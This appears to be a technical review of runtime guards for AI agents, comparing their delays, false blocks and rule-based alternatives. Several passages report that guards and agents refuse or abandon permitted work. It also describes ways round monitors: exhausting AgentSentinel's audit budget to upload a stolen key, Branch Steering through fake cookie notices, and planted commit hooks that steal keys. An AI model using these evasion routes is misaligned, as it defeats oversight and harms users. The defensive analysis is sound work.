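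An attacker could exploit this. At 2.1 seconds per query, a malicious script would need 52 or 53 model queries to exhaust the budget, perhaps by opening that many unfamiliar files, and could then upload a stolen key unchecked. Every query would have to end in approval, since a refusal kills the process. A slower auditor makes the attack easier because fewer queries are needed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful operations could escape the audit when a tool call contains very many sensitive ones. They suggest reviewing the logs later, which could reveal the theft but not prevent it. None of their five attacks on the guard itself tried to exhaust the budget.

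Both Argus and Gopalakrishna's guard fail closed, meaning they block an operation if the check can't be completed. In a test with a one-second deadline, Gopalakrishna's guard reset the connection after 1,001 milliseconds. Hempel and colleagues' guard treats a failed model call or an unreadable answer as a refusal.

A guard that fails closed refuses any operation it can't check in time, so an attacker gains nothing by slowing it down, but a slow model can make it refuse harmless operations. In *Parallax*, more than 5% of queries to Claude Haiku 4.5 took over 3 seconds, and 1% took over 4.8 seconds. A guard using that model with a 3-second deadline would have refused more than 5% of operations just because the check was late. Kashyap and colleagues don't say how long Argus waits.

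### Argus's 21 milliseconds

The only delay Kashyap and colleagues publish is the average of 21.2 milliseconds that Argus takes to attach its monitoring programs to the agent, which happens once per session. This figure does not measure the length of a hold.

The Argus paper argues that a delay of 21 milliseconds is negligible because the agent's calls to its own model take seconds. But an operation that reaches Argus's auditor also has to wait for a call to a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, which is likely to take many times longer than that. The paper reports neither how long these waits last nor how many operations reached the auditor, so the estimate made for AgentSentinel can't be repeated for Argus. Argus probably queries its model less often than AgentSentinel does, since reads and most writes inside the project never wait for a verdict.

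### Ways to shorten the wait

The most effective way to save time is to reserve the model for doubtful cases. In *Agent-Sentry*, quick checks based on where the data in a call came from settled all but 3.1% of decisions. This cut the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds, when the model checked every action, to 0.07 seconds. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), the guard draws up a plan once per task from the user's request and the list of tools. Ordinary code compares each call with the plan, and a reasoning model examines only the calls that don't fit. Claude Code's classifier runs its slower second stage only on actions that the first stage flags. In all three systems, a harmful action that gets past the quick check never reaches the more careful one.

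*SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling agents, goes further and argues that a check should never need a model call while the agent is running. It says such a call doubles the delay of each step and is as unpredictable as the agent it is supposed to control. The delay doubles only if the checker is as slow as the agent. The measurements above show that a smaller model can be faster, but speed doesn't answer the objection about unpredictability.

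A checking model that writes less also shortens the delay, but a verdict without reasons is harder to act on. *SAFETY SENTRY* points out that a person who receives an alert from Llama Guard 3 has to go back through the whole record to find out what was wrong. The test of ActPlane without its explanations showed that agents need reasons too.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) checks only once, just before the agent's final reply, on the grounds that checking after every tool call would make the agent noticeably slower. The check covers the whole run and can withhold a harmful reply. But the tool calls have already taken effect by then, so the check can detect harmful file changes and network connections but not prevent them.

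The agent can also keep working while it waits for the verdict. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system where a person decides on held actions and the agent may submit other actions in the meantime. Hempel and colleagues let the agent continue even with work that depends on the held operation. If the agent writes a file, their guard puts the change in a private copy that only the agent can see. If the agent sends a request that would change something elsewhere, the guard holds the request and returns a stand-in reply. The guard applies the changes and sends the request only after approval.

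Postponing the check sometimes also gives the auditor better evidence. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, a planted guide tells an agent to install a script that runs whenever someone commits code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so the auditor can't tell much from the write alone. The guard holds the write while the agent carries on. When the agent commits its work, the script runs and tries to send out the user's private key. The guard blocks the upload, and the auditor discards the script based on this new evidence of what it does.

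Some operations can't be postponed this way. An agent fetching a web page needs the real content, so the guard has to allow or block the request before it is sent, and an agent doing research online may still wait often. The prototype can postpone only one group of changes at a time, so if another operation needs to be held, the guard has to decide on the first group.

This design gives up little safety, because nothing takes effect outside the virtual machine before the guard releases it. But the agent completes fewer tasks. On AgentDyn, whose tasks make the agent change its plans as it goes, the guard cut the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 55.5% to 37.1%. When the agent continued past one held operation, its success rate was 90% of the usual rate. This fell to 62% with two or more held operations, because later steps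 relied on results that the agent didn't yet have.

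## How often is harmless work blocked, and what does a wrong block cost?

When a guard refuses a harmless operation, the agent has to find another way to do the work, ask the user, or give up. It is hard to compare guards on how often this happens, because their developers count different things:

| Guard | What counts as one false block | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSentinel | A task in which the guard refused a harmless operation and the agent could not work around it | 0% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 1.7% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 18.3% (GPT-4o), 23.3% (GPT-4-Turbo) |
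| Argus | A harmless scenario in which the guard raised an alert | 0% (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.7), 4.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.6), 27.9% (GLM-5.2) |
| Claude Code's auto mode | A single harmless tool call that the guard refused | 0.4% |

The 0.4% can't be compared directly with the 23.3%, because it is a rate per action rather than per task. AgentSentinel held about 83 events per task in the runs that Hu and colleagues counted. If the auditor wrongly refused 0.3% of those events, independently of one another, about 22% of tasks would contain a false block. AgentSentinel's worst result could therefore come from an auditor about as accurate as Claude Code's. This estimate is rough, because the event count comes from runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the published rates leave out refusals that the agent worked around.

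An alert from Argus doesn't always mean a block, because Argus lets reads go ahead and reviews some of them afterwards. Each rate covers only 43 scenarios, so 27.9% is 12 scenarios, and no alerts in 43 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Argus used the same auditing model with every agent, so the spread from 0% to 27.9% seems to come from how the agents worked. In AgentSentinel's tests, the same model was both agent and auditor, so the spread in its rates could come from either role.

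Other developers count how many harmless calls are flagged, but a flag may only trigger a closer check. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, a reasoning model reviewed 73 harmless tool calls that a simpler check had flagged and released 23. After this review, about a third of the harmless tasks still contained at least one flagged call.

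### Why guards refuse harmless work

Most of AgentSentinel's false blocks involved `apt`, the program that installs software on Ubuntu Linux. `apt` needs administrator rights, and the auditing model treated using those rights with an outside download as unsafe, even when the task called for the software. Hu and colleagues also ran Llama Guard 4 on the same tasks, and it produced false blocks in 33.75% of them. It classified most ordinary commands as abuse of a code interpreter, so it is poorly suited to agents that work mostly by running commands.

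With Argus, GLM-5.2 triggered twelve alerts. Destinations that the agent learned during web tasks caused five of them, and Kashyap and colleagues give the same cause for two more, from tasks built to probe Argus's permission rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 triggered two alerts by listing the running processes as part of ordinary process management, which is also how an attack on the monitor begins.

In all but one of these cases, the guard refused or flagged something that is common in attacks but that the task also needed. The exception is the half-typed command, which AgentSentinel's auditor flagged before it was complete.

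### A small error rate over a long session

To see what auto mode's 0.4% means for a whole session, suppose that the classifier checks n harmless actions and wrongly refuses each one with probability f, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false block is then

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions (f = 0.004) and a session has 200 checked actions (n = 200), the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. The average is 0.8 false blocks per session. With 50 checked actions, the chance of at least one falls to 18%.

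False blocks are probably not independent of each other. If they were, three given actions in a row would all be wrongly blocked only about once in 16 million times. But according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure. For example, a developer whose company uploads files to an internal server that the classifier doesn't recognise may get the same refusal every time. If errors cluster like this, the average stays at 0.8 false blocks per session, but fewer than 55% of sessions contain one, and the affected sessions contain several.

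*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) provides one figure from real use to compare with this. A team at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, found that roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May included a refusal by auto mode, whether correct or wrong. If every refusal had been wrong and the errors independent, 10% would correspond to only about 26 checked actions per session. That low number could mean that Gusto's sessions are short (one of its engineers works in twenty-minute bursts), that the classifier has improved since March, or that the errors cluster, but the 10% figure alone can't show which.

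### How many refusals are correct?

Anthropic takes Gusto's 10% refusal rate as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate tasks. That conclusion also requires knowing how many of the refusals were correct, which depends heavily on how often agents attempt something harmful.

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that auto mode misses 17% of harmful actions, as it did in Anthropic's small set of real overreaching actions. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful, and the guard refuses 83 of them. It also refuses 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless actions, which is about 400. Only 83 of the 483 refusals are correct, or about one in six. In general, if r is the share of actions that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate, the share of refusals that are correct is

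r(1 − m) / [r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f]

The result changes greatly with r, which is an invented figure here:

| Harmful actions | Correct refusals per 100,000 actions | Wrong refusals per 100,000 actions | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

The calculation also assumes that the two error rates, which come from different sets of actions, both apply to the same traffic.

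If most refusals are wrong, users will usually be right to override them, but they may get into the habit and override the correct ones too, just as users came to approve nearly every permission prompt. It would also make no sense to end the agent's session at the first refusal. Both Argus and Claude Code therefore try to limit the disruption a wrong block causes.

### What happens after a refusal

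Argus kills only the offending process and its children, so the agent keeps its context and can plan another approach. Kashyap and colleagues set the limit of ten interventions per session after trying 5, 10, 15 and 20 in preliminary tests. Ten was the smallest of these that no harmless session came close to reaching.

According to the Argus paper's abstract, the agent receives "structured feedback" after a block, but the design section describes only the killed command's exit status, which doesn't explain why the command was killed. In ActPlane's tests, agents corrected themselves much less often when an error came without an explanation, so Argus may lose some of the benefit of letting the agent continue.

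When Claude Code blocks an action, it returns the refusal as the result of the tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. In most sessions, the only reason given is the name of the rule the action broke, such as "Data Exfiltration". The user gets a notification and can approve a retry from a list of recently blocked actions.

The user can also approve the action in the conversation, but the approval must be specific. For example, "You can force-push" does not let the agent overwrite the change history on a server unless the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action, and some blocks stay in place whatever the user writes. Anthropic advises organisations to prevent repeated false blocks on routine internal work by listing the infrastructure they trust.

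Auto mode hands over to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and resumes once the user approves the action. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code ended unattended runs at this limit, but according to the current documentation it refuses the action and lets the agent continue. A few false blocks can therefore no longer end an overnight run. Repeated attempts at harmful actions no longer end the run either, although each attempt still has to pass the classifier.

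Claude Code also blocks an action when a separate safety check refuses the classifier's own request, so some blocks don't come from the classifier's judgement. Claude Code sends no notification of these blocks and doesn't add the action to the list the user can approve from, which makes them harder to notice and undo. They also don't count towards either limit. Yang and colleagues encountered this kind of block when they used Claude Opus 5.5 as the classifier, and false blocks rose sharply.

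### When retrying is wasteful

Anthropic writes that a false block means a single retry and that the agent usually finds another path, but doesn't say how often it finds one. The agent's chances of doing so seem to depend on what the guard blocks.

In one of Hu and colleagues' case studies, an agent running on GPT-4o had to extract the text from a PDF file. It tried to install the Poppler tools with `apt`, but AgentSentinel blocked the command because installing software modifies the system. The agent then tried to download Poppler's source code and compile it. AgentSentinel blocked this for the same reason, and the agent abandoned the task.

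The second attempt had little chance of success because AgentSentinel was blocking the addition of software, and the agent had no suitable program already. By contrast, the agent that had to delete subdirectories could get past the block by deleting them one by one. Hu and colleagues suggest that agents should avoid repeating actions that carry the same risk. It would probably be better still to ask the user when a second refusal is for the same reason as the first. A limit of three refusals in a row might not have helped, since the agent that needed software gave up when its second approach failed.

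*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents still complete a task after a guard refuses one of their calls. The agents handle customer service for a simulated shop, and one of the guards tested uses a language model to check every call that would change a record. This guard refused at least one call in 307 of the harmless conversations, or 24.7%. Many of these refusals did no lasting damage, and some were correct. For example, the guard sometimes refused a change because the agent had not yet asked the customer to confirm it, then approved the call once the agent had asked. But in 101 conversations the guard never approved a call that the task required, and 100 of those conversations failed.

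A second guard, which applied fixed rules to the shop's records, refused a call in only 2.6% of harmless conversations and never permanently blocked a required call. Across conversations with and without an attack, the agent still reached the correct outcome in 91.7% of those where the rules refused a call, compared with 64.6% of those where the language model did.

These agents can change a record only through the shop's own tools, so a permanent refusal often leaves them no other way to do the task. An agent working on a computer can usually do the same thing in several ways, so it should recover more often. Some coding agents still give up too early. *AgentGuard* (2026) added 15 learned rules to a coding agent, and reviewers compared its runs with and without them. The rules made 129 runs safer, but 29 of these also lost harmless work. Another 26 runs lost harmless work without becoming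 any safer. *AgentGuard* concludes that the main remaining problem is that agents abandon feasible work after a rule intervenes.

Recovery also adds work, even when it succeeds. *S³* (2026) compared versions of one guard and found that helping the agent recover took substantially more guard calls than only blocking risky actions, because the agent needs extra steps and the guard has to check those too.

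### The effect on finished tasks

Argus seems to reduce task completion very little. Kashyap and colleagues report an average drop of 0.7 percentage points across the four models. With GLM-5.2, the model with the most false alerts, completion fell by only 0.8 points, from 98.4% to 97.6%.

The paper attributes these figures to harmless runs in its conclusion but to runs with an attack in its detailed results. The numbers fit only the attack runs. For example, one suite has a completion rate of 86.7%, which is 13 of its 15 attack scenarios and is not possible with five harmless tasks. Across all the suites, the agents failed to complete 8 of 504 tasks without Argus and 11 with it, a difference of 0.6 percentage points.

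Kashyap and colleagues give no completion rate for harmless runs under Argus. Argus probably lowers it only slightly, because the user tasks are the same as in the runs under attack. GLM-5.2 completed every web task under attack, even though Argus had raised an alert in every harmless run of those tasks. Either the agent found another way to finish, or the flagged operations were not essential.

Hu and colleagues report that 4.2% of tasks failed with AgentSentinel running, and conclude that the guard has minimal impact on the agent's work. That figure leaves out tasks ruined by a false block, because each run is put into a single category and those tasks fall into a different one. Together the two categories make up 15% of runs. Some of those tasks would have failed anyway, since 5.8% failed on average without a guard.

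A guard's false-alarm rate is also a poor predictor of how much harmless work it prevents. In Kashyap and colleagues' comparison on GPT-5.1, the document filter DataSentinel raised false alarms in 20.9% of harmless scenarios, yet the agent completed all its tasks. CaMeL raised false alarms in only 4.7%, but task completion fell to 77%. An agent can often finish a task without a document that a filter withholds. CaMeL restricts what the agent may plan, which can stop legitimate work without raising an alarm.

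### AIRGuard's measure of excessive caution

Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AIRGuard*, report excessive caution and task completion separately. Their guard checks whether the user's task authorises each tool call. A language model then judges the harmless runs and marks those with clear *over-defence*, such as refusing a legitimate task outright or mistaking harmless behaviour for an attack. One of their two benchmarks, DTAP-150, includes 50 harmless tasks in areas such as coding, finance and law:

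| Agent's model | Harmless tasks completed, no guard | Harmless tasks completed, AIRGuard | Over-defence with AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 76% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 72% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86% | 75% | 6% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 90% | 78% | 8% |

On the other benchmark, AgentTrap, which tests add-on skills and helper scripts for agents, over-defence was only 2% to 4%, and completion fell by no more than 4 points. Not all of this over-defence comes from AIRGuard, because the judge marked 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmless runs as over-defence even without a guard.

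The judge's over-defence measure misses a lot of lost work. With the two GPT models on DTAP-150, completion fell by 11 and 12 percentage points, but the judge marked only 6% and 8% of runs. The gap is wider for ARGUS, a defence Qin and colleagues tested for comparison (unrelated to Kashyap and colleagues' guard of the same name). Completion with the GPT models fell from 86% and 90% to 60%, yet the judge found no over-defence. An agent that fails because a guard keeps blocking its calls may never refuse anything in words, so the judge has nothing obvious to mark. Task completion is the better measure of how much harmless work a guard prevents.

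Whether a guard is worth the harmless tasks it disrupts depends on how common attacks are. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on DTAP-150, AIRGuard cut the attack success rate from 7% to 1%, but completion of harmless tasks fell by 18 percentage points. If one task in 100 contained an attack and these rates held, about 300 fewer harmless tasks would be completed for each attack the guard stopped. The figure would be about 50 for GPT-5.3-codex, which is more vulnerable without a guard.

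## When can rules or a plan fixed in advance replace the audit?

Much of the delay and many of the wrong verdicts described so far come from the language model that judges held operations. A guard can do without that model if someone decides beforehand what the agent may do, either by writing rules or by fixing the whole plan.

### What rules do better

Rule checks are almost instant. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) timed a guard that combines explicit rules with a small classifier. The rules took 0.01 milliseconds per check, and the classifier took 75 milliseconds per verdict. Replacing the classifier with a larger language model increased the total time to review a harmless task from 1.3 seconds to 4.8 seconds.

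A rule also gives the same verdict on the same action every time, and planted text can't add an exception to it. Claude Code's classifier, by contrast, sometimes gives different verdicts on the same action in different runs.

Because a rule's behaviour is fixed, its author can sometimes prove what it will never allow. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) did this for a guard of the same name from Google DeepMind. Tether runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system and holds its web requests at a proxy. It uses the system calls to identify which files the command read, copied or uploaded, and keeps the changes only if the rules allow all of them. The rules also depend on earlier steps. For example, an agent may upload a harmless status report, but once it has copied a confidential inventory into that report, Tether refuses the same upload command. Sistla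 and colleagues proved that under their rules, data labelled secret can never reach an outside host, however many steps the agent takes. The proof assumes that Tether interprets the system calls correctly.

They then compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode on recorded runs of coding agents, 344 with an attack and 1,590 without:

| Guard | Attacks stopped | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
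| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, given Tether's rules as text | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The third row suggests that telling a model the rules is a poor substitute for enforcing them. Auto mode applied the list of permitted hosts inconsistently, and in both versions it failed to detect attacks hidden inside scripts.

The comparison's setup favours Tether, though. It excludes runs with actions Tether can't follow, such as background processes or database queries, and Sistla and colleagues refined the rules on runs from the same benchmarks. The two guards performed similarly on the larger benchmark, where Tether stopped all 145 attacks and blocked 5.0% of harmless runs, while auto mode stopped 142 attacks and blocked 5.7% of harmless runs.

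### What rules leave out

An open-ended task can need an operation that nobody listed beforehand. Li and colleagues measured how defences based on rules or plans affect task completion on AgentDyn, their benchmark of such tasks. An agent using GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks with no defence. Drift, which sets limits from an initial plan but can relax them, lowered this to 30%. Progent, which updates the agent's tool permissions as it works, lowered it to 7%. CaMeL, which fixes the whole plan at the start, completed no tasks with any of the four models tested.

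That zero probably overstates the problem. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorted the same 60 tasks by what the request leaves open. Only 12 leave the actions open, while 30 leave open values such as a name or an amount, and 18 are fully specified. A fixed plan should be able to complete at least some of the 18. CaMeL also needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks, which is why *AutoDojo* did not run it on AgentDyn. Missing policies may therefore explain part of the failure.

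Rules are also hard to write. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, points out that hand-written rules only move the bottleneck from the model to the policy engineer. A mechanical check then applies a faulty rule exactly as written. Tether's 24 rules were revised repeatedly with a language model's help, and each task still needed its own list of sensitive files and permitted hosts.

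Some harmful actions break no rule that software can check. Sistla and colleagues count 28% of the runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other as requiring a model to read the content, for example to notice malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit.

### ContractWarden: a contract for each task

In *ContractWarden* (2026), Cui, Gu and colleagues keep the rules simple enough for a person to approve them before each task. The user maintains a list of files and directories worth protecting. A language model may propose a setting for each one, but a person makes the final choice. The contract is then a function that gives every listed item one of three values:

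Γ: listed items → {allow, deny, no_egress}

*Allow* adds no restriction. *Deny* refuses operations such as opening, deleting or renaming the file. *No_egress* lets a process read the file but then blocks that process from sending data over the network. The agent's program can't start until the kernel has the complete contract, so a failed installation prevents the program from running.

The restriction spreads through processes and files much as the marks in Argus's taint tracking do. Each process or file x has a state (L, E), where L records the tasks it has been in contact with and E is 1 if it may no longer send data. When data can flow from one to another, the receiver's state becomes

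(L₁ ∨ L₂, E₁ ∨ E₂)

The symbol ∨ means "or", so E can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The kernel checks E when a process opens a connection and again whenever it sends data. A program therefore can't evade the restriction by connecting first and reading the file afterwards.

Suppose a user marks a customer list *no_egress* and asks for the number of customers in each region. A script can read the list and save the totals, but neither the script nor any program in the task that later reads the totals can go online. No model has to decide whether the totals are confidential. But the agent can't publish the totals even if the user asks, because ContractWarden has no list of permitted hosts and gives the task no way to lift the restriction.

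The restriction might even cut an agent off from its own model. If the agent's main process is under the contract and receives output from a command that read a *no_egress* file, the process would presumably become restricted too and lose its connection to a remote model. Cui and colleagues did not test ContractWarden with real agents, so it's unclear how agents would handle this.

The evaluation tested 19 properties of the enforcement, 30 times each, and all 570 runs gave the expected result. In one test, a process wrote protected data to a file, and a second process could no longer use the network after reading it. These results show that the kernel applies a contract as intended on the paths the guard covers. The tests didn't measure how often people would choose the right settings, or provide an attack success rate to compare with Argus's.

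In programs that do little except open and read files, ContractWarden added 12% to 13% to the running time on a virtual machine and 36% to 62% on a physical one. ActPlane added 33% to 61% on the virtual machine and 137% to 179% on the physical one. The percentages look high because each file operation is so fast. In a separate test, opening, reading and closing a file a million times took 1.02 seconds instead of 0.76, or about a quarter of a microsecond more per cycle. The timings exclude the person's decision at the start, which is likely to be the longest wait.

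### A plan written before the agent sees the screen

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue that attacker-controlled text can mislead an auditor such as AgentSentinel's. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, they adapt CaMeL to agents that work through the screen, so that the model choosing the actions never reads such text.

A planning model receives the user's request and writes a program containing every action the agent may take, with branches for what it might find. A second model looks at the screen, but it can only answer questions written into the plan, such as where a button is or whether a cookie notice is visible. Ordinary software runs the program, using the answers to choose branches and position clicks. The planner has to anticipate so much that its plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for the simpler tasks in AgentDojo.

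This design guarantees *control-flow integrity*, which means the agent takes only the actions in the plan, in the order and under the conditions the planner wrote. If a web page tells the agent to email a password and the plan contains no such step, the agent cannot send it. The guarantee doesn't cover the second model's answers, which an attacker can still influence.

Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. They tested it on 109 tasks from the OSWorld desktop benchmark that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence. With the defence, and Claude reading the screen, the agent completed 62 of them (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. The first-attempt figure is closer to what a user would experience, because counting the best of five assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked. It slightly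 understates the performance kept, though, because even without the defence Claude would probably not complete all 109 tasks a second time.

The 19% improvement also reported for UI-TARS, a small open model, counts the best of three attempts with the defence but only a single attempt without it. When the agent had one attempt in both cases, it completed 51 tasks with the defence and 60 without. The defence used 1.9 times as many tokens.

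Attackers can still change what the second model sees so that the agent takes the wrong branch or clicks the wrong thing, which Foerster and colleagues call *Branch Steering*. In one attack, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The plan includes a step for accepting cookies, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. In another, small changes to an advertisement's pixels make the model choose a different link elsewhere on the page. Both attacks got past defences that compared the screen with the page's underlying structure or used another model as a check. Those defences also raised false alarms on 3 or 4 of 17 harmless tasks.

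More serious harm is harder to cause this way. An attacker can redirect a payment only if the plan already includes one, and has to fool the model at least twice, for instance about the recipient and the confirm button. Stealing data requires a plan that reads something and sends something.

### AIRGuard: limited authority with a judgement of risk

In AIRGuard, content an agent reads may inform its actions but can't authorise them. For example, an agent can learn a web address for "audit reports" from a manual, but the manual doesn't give it permission to send reports there.

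The guard translates each tool call into a common form that records the capability used, the target, the expected effect and the content that prompted the call. It compares that record with the agent's current *authority*, which lists the permitted capabilities and targets and expires after a set time or number of steps. Only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can grant authority. A step can have less authority than the whole task, but never more.

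For sensitive calls, AIRGuard also estimates the risk, for example by inspecting a script for signs that it reads credentials. This estimate can make the decision stricter but can't authorise a call that the rules don't cover. AIRGuard can allow the call, allow and log it, ask the user, inspect it further, run it in a sandbox, quarantine it or block it. It also keeps a history of the session to detect dangerous sequences, such as reading a secret and then sending data.

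In one test case from Qin and colleagues, an agent has to update a presentation with a helper script that secretly adds an extra slide. AIRGuard blocked the script because the agent was authorised to read and write but not to run programs, and the agent reported that it could not complete the task. AIRGuard didn't need to detect the extra slide, but it would presumably have blocked a harmless script too.

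On the AgentTrap benchmark, AIRGuard cut the attack success rate from 36.3% to 5.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 63.7% to 9.9% for GPT-5.3-codex. Much of the benefit comes from enforcing the policy in code. On DTAP-150 with GPT-5.4-mini, putting the policy in the agent's prompt lowered attack success only from 22% to 17%, while the full guard lowered it to 4%. However, the full guard also reduced the number of harmless tasks the agent completed, which the prompt alone did not.

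Of the 17 attacks that still succeeded against the two GPT models on AgentTrap, 11 got through because AIRGuard did not recognise the decisive step as risky. Its rules therefore don't remove the need for good judgement when a harmful step looks like part of the task.

### How the designs compare with hold-and-audit

The last column describes guards such as Argus, where a language model judges whatever the rules leave undecided.

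| | ContractWarden | CaMeL for computer use | AIRGuard | Hold-and-audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the policy | A person approves it for each task | A model writes the plan from the user's request | The task and trusted policies set the authority | An administrator sets general rules, and the auditor interprets the task |
| Unforeseen but legitimate operation | Goes ahead unless it breaks a restriction on a listed file | Cannot happen, so the task may fail | May need inspection or the user's consent, or fail | Goes ahead if the auditor finds that it fits the task |
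| Cost of a mistake | An unlisted file has no protection, and an overly strict setting can cut off the network | A missing branch ends the task, and a misread screen can lead to a wrong click | Authority that is too narrow stops useful work, and a misjudged risk lets harm through | A wrong verdict blocks useful work or lets harm through |
| What is guaranteed | The kernel enforces the contract for listed files on the paths it covers | No action outside the plan | Untrusted content can't grant authority, if the guard interprets the call correctly | A held operation waits for a verdict, which may be wrong |

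ContractWarden can replace the audit when the user knows which files matter and can accept the agent losing network access after it reads them. It is much less useful for a task such as sending selected figures from a confidential file to a client, because the restriction blocks the selected figures along with the rest.

A fixed plan suits routine work in familiar applications, especially if a failed run has minor consequences. When an agent researches something on the web or investigates an unfamiliar bug, it often has to see what it finds before it can decide what to do next. An auditor can approve a step chosen this way, but it may also approve one suggested by an attacker, and Argus's results on web pages and search results show how often that can happen.

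### Rules first, then the audit

Most guards in use or under development combine fixed rules with an audit. AgentSentinel's rules and stored approvals settle most held events, and most of Codex's actions stay inside the sandbox, so they need no review. *AgentKernel* (2026) also proposes applying fixed rules first. Before each tool runs, its guard lists the files and hosts the tool may use, and the kernel enforces the list. A language model can be added to handle unusual cases.

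Language models can also draft rules before the agent starts. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts them from tool descriptions, records of harmless work and successful attacks. Software checks the drafts and an administrator confirms them, so a bad rule can be caught before it affects a running agent. *Soteria* (2026) makes a fixed plan more flexible by letting the agent choose another action from the remaining steps after a monitor blocks a tool call that would break a specification.

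A guard that combines fixed rules with an audit can guarantee only the restrictions that its auditor cannot override. AIRGuard's risk estimate can only add restrictions, so the limits on authority stay in force even when the estimate is wrong. Argus's auditor can release an operation that the rules did not authorise, which lets the agent do unforeseen work but makes the auditor's mistakes more dangerous. A guard could use both arrangements, with a few prohibitions that no model can lift and an audit for operations that the rules do not cover.

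The harmless runs that Tether blocked suggest which decisions could move from fixed rules to an audit. Of these 74 runs, 57 involved an edit to a protected file or a connection to a host that the task had not mentioned. Sistla and colleagues suggest that the guard could ask about such cases instead of refusing them. An auditor could answer some of those questions, while the rule against sending out secrets stayed absolute. Sistla and colleagues also suggest adding a model that examines file contents, to catch harm that shows only there.
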